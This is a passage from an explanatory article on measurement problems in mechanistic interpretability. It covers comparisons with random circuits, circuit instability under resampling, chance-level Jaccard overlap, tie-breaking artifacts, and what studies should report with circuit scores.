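Shi and colleagues therefore add two more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than a chosen proportion of random circuits, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. The researcher can make the sufficiency test harder by using larger random circuits, up to the point where many of them contain the entire candidate circuit and so should be about as faithful.

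Comparing a circuit with more random circuits supports a stronger claim. If a circuit beats all of $n$ random circuits, the researcher can be 95% confident that it beats at least a proportion $0.05^{1/n}$ of all such circuits. This proportion is 97% for 100 random circuits but only 37% for three.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 token-copying circuits with random circuits 100 times, and the discovered circuit performed better every time. The random circuits did not have to connect the input to the output. In the largest model, the circuits had less than 3% of the edges, and a random 3% will rarely contain a working route, so outperforming them is a necessary but easy test. A stronger result is that removing the discovered circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

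Random circuits show whether the choice of edges matters, but they come from a network that has learned the task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeat a 2025 warning about "dead salmon" artefacts, named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show activity in a dead fish. The equivalent in interpretability is a plausible explanation of a network with random, untrained weights.

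The share explained does not prevent this problem because it is measured relative to the network's own gap, however small. An untrained network might favour "Mary" over "John" by a hundredth of a nat, and a search could still find a circuit that reproduces most of that preference. A direct control is to run the entire search on an untrained copy of the network and report the best explanation found, along with the raw size of the gap.

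### New data, new circuit

Even in a trained network, a search can return a different circuit each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat an edge's importance as a quantity to be estimated from a sample. Patching an edge on one prompt, with one replacement input, gives an exact effect. But a circuit is supposed to describe a whole population of prompts, so researchers average the effect over a sample and keep the edges whose average is above a cutoff.

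Suppose an edge has an effect of 1 on a tenth of all prompts and no effect on the rest, so its true average effect is 0.1. In a random sample of 100 prompts, the average will be below 0.09 about a third of the time. A cutoff of 0.09 will therefore remove the edge from about a third of the circuits found from such samples, even though the model is the same.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers varied each part of the process in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement and completing a date range. They resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the circuit search on each sample. They also drew new datasets, paraphrased the prompts (except for subject–verb agreement), added different amounts of noise to create the replacement inputs, and changed settings such as whether to combine effects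 by their mean or median. For each set of circuits, they measured the overlap in edges and how often each circuit's answer differed from the model's.

Méloux and colleagues computed the effects of individual edges exactly for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that they varied widely between prompts. EAP and its variants added further error. The resulting circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change, and no method was consistently more stable than the others. The researchers recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

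Such reports usually give the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It has the same problem with size as faithfulness does. Two random circuits that each keep a proportion $k$ of the edges have an expected overlap of about

$$\frac{k^2}{2k - k^2} = \frac{k}{2-k}.$$

Larger circuits overlap more by chance, which can make them look more stable. Seth and colleagues found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 between circuits from three resamples, which suggest much more stability than the variance analysis does. However, their circuits kept 70% of the components, so chance alone would give an overlap of 0.54. For circuits with 3% of the edges, chance would give 0.015.

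### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

A low overlap could mean that the model uses different mechanisms on different inputs, or only that the search could have returned any of several equally good circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried to separate these possibilities by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the tokens were. Each prompt contained five tokens, a target token, ten other tokens, and then the first five again, after which the model had to repeat the target. The researchers drew the tokens from one of four bands of frequency in the model's training data, or from a mixture of bands. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions, with new prompts each time.

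| Pythia model | Edges kept | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Overlap by chance | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
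| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The chance column uses the formula above. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words differently.

The last two columns are evidence against this. The researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions (the common core) and added the edges selected in only one condition. This raised accuracy almost as much on other bands as on the band the edges came from. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1–3 points. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

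Repeated searches within one band support a similar conclusion. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, but a circuit did about as well on the prompts used in another search as on its own. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from ACDC selecting among interchangeable routes. This fits the non-identifiability that exhaustive searches had found in tiny networks.

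A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the prompt's first token: copy a token from the prompt, or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs. The method detected this difference. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

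The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the more common bands had 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained more of the edges that common words need. This explanation is plausible, and the pattern did not recur when they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement. Even if size explains the gap, the common-word circuits cannot fully replace the rare-word ones. The method also kept or removed each edge at all text positions at once, so it could have missed mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions.

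Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found the opposite problem, a high overlap that was mostly an artifact of sorting. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in simple logical proofs written in Lean. One model was dense, and another had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections, then compared the two models' lists.

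The lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so both lists tended to fill up with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the models or the circuits, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head.

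Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an index of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline that favours high-scoring groups. Even repeated searches in the same model need a random baseline, because their overlap of 0.78–0.80 was only slightly above the 0.75–0.77 for random selections of the same size.

Some of their conclusions held up better. They took models that began reinforcement learning from different starting points and ranked them by the proportion of the network each circuit used. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or changed how the graph represented attention. This suggests that a circuit's size can be reproducible even when the search doesn't consistently find the same components.

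Sheng and Fu also counted bridge nodes, which belong to the circuit for a proof that combines several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Bridge nodes made up 34% of the circuit in the group of models whose accuracy on combined proofs improved by 25 percentage points, and 16% in the group that improved by 31 points. The other groups improved less, and bridge nodes made up at most 5% of their circuits. Of the top two groups, the one with the larger share of bridge nodes improved less, and two cases are weak evidence for a general relationship. Ablation gave more direct evidence that bridge nodes matter for combining rules. Removing them from one sparse model lowered its accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on single rules stayed above 99%.

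Both studies suggest that comparing edge lists is a poor way to decide whether two circuits share a mechanism. Within one model, running each circuit on the other's inputs is more informative. That test has no simple equivalent for models with different weights. The low overlaps that Sheng and Fu report don't show that the dense and sparse models reason differently.

### What to report with a score

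Sheng and Fu end with a list of things that studies should state, including the rule for breaking ties. Together with the other results here, it suggests that a reader who wants to reproduce a score or compare it with another needs at least:

- the model, the prompts, and the replacement input for each prompt
- the units of the graph, and whether the test ablated edges or nodes, at which positions
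- the formula, with the raw values for the circuit, the full model and the baseline
- the circuit's size and how the researchers counted it, preferably with scores at several sizes
- the search method, its cutoff and its rule for ties
- the number of random circuits in the comparison and how the researchers drew them
- the variation in both the score and the circuit when they repeated the search on new data

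CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues' software, covers much of this list. It stores a circuit in one file with the model, task, search method and settings, and evaluates it in six ways. The first runs everything outside the circuit on replacement inputs, and the second replaces those parts with zeros or averages. The other four measure stability under resampling, robustness to different replacement inputs such as paraphrases, performance against random circuits of the same size, and transfer to a related task.

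Their tests of six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small show why one number is not enough. The last column shows how many of 15 heads from the published circuit are among each method's 15 highest-ranked components.

| Search method | Score with replacement inputs | Score with zeros | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 100% | 88% | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 100% | 70% | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 100% | 22% | 10 |
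| ACDC | 21% | 4% | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 49% | 71% | 5 |
| CD-T | 89% | 100% | 0 |

The first three methods have the same score in one column and very different scores in the next. In another experiment, a circuit for refusing harmful requests scored 85% with replacement inputs and −261% with zeros. The software follows good practice by reporting the negative value instead of rounding it up to zero, and by marking a score as invalid when the gap in the denominator is too small or has the wrong sign.

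In the CD-T row, the last column measures overlap with the published circuit for only the 15 highest-ranked components, while the scores are for a circuit that keeps about 109 of the model's 156 heads and MLPs. Seth and colleagues describe CD-T as a faithful circuit that shares no heads with the published one, but some or all of the published heads may be in the scored circuit, ranked below the top 15.

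The comparison with random circuits is also weaker than it looks. The software divides the circuit's result by the random circuits' average. This gives no usable ratio when the average is zero or negative, as it was in seven of twelve tests across six models. Most of the other experiments used a single random seed.

High scores also didn't reliably predict a circuit's usefulness. Seth and colleagues used ten ways of ranking components to decide which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B to remove. Rankings with higher scores on replacement inputs tended to preserve less accuracy on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of −0.78), though they caution that this result covers only one model and one task. When they instead stored some weights at lower precision, the score with zeros did predict how much accuracy the model kept.

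The largest gap in the six-part evaluation is that nearly all of the experiments fix circuit size at 70% of the components, so a reader can't tell whether a method that scores 100% at that size would still do well at 5%. The fixed size also affects methods differently. ACDC's search normally determines how many edges to keep, and Seth and colleagues attribute its low scores to forcing its results into a set number of nodes, not to the search itself.
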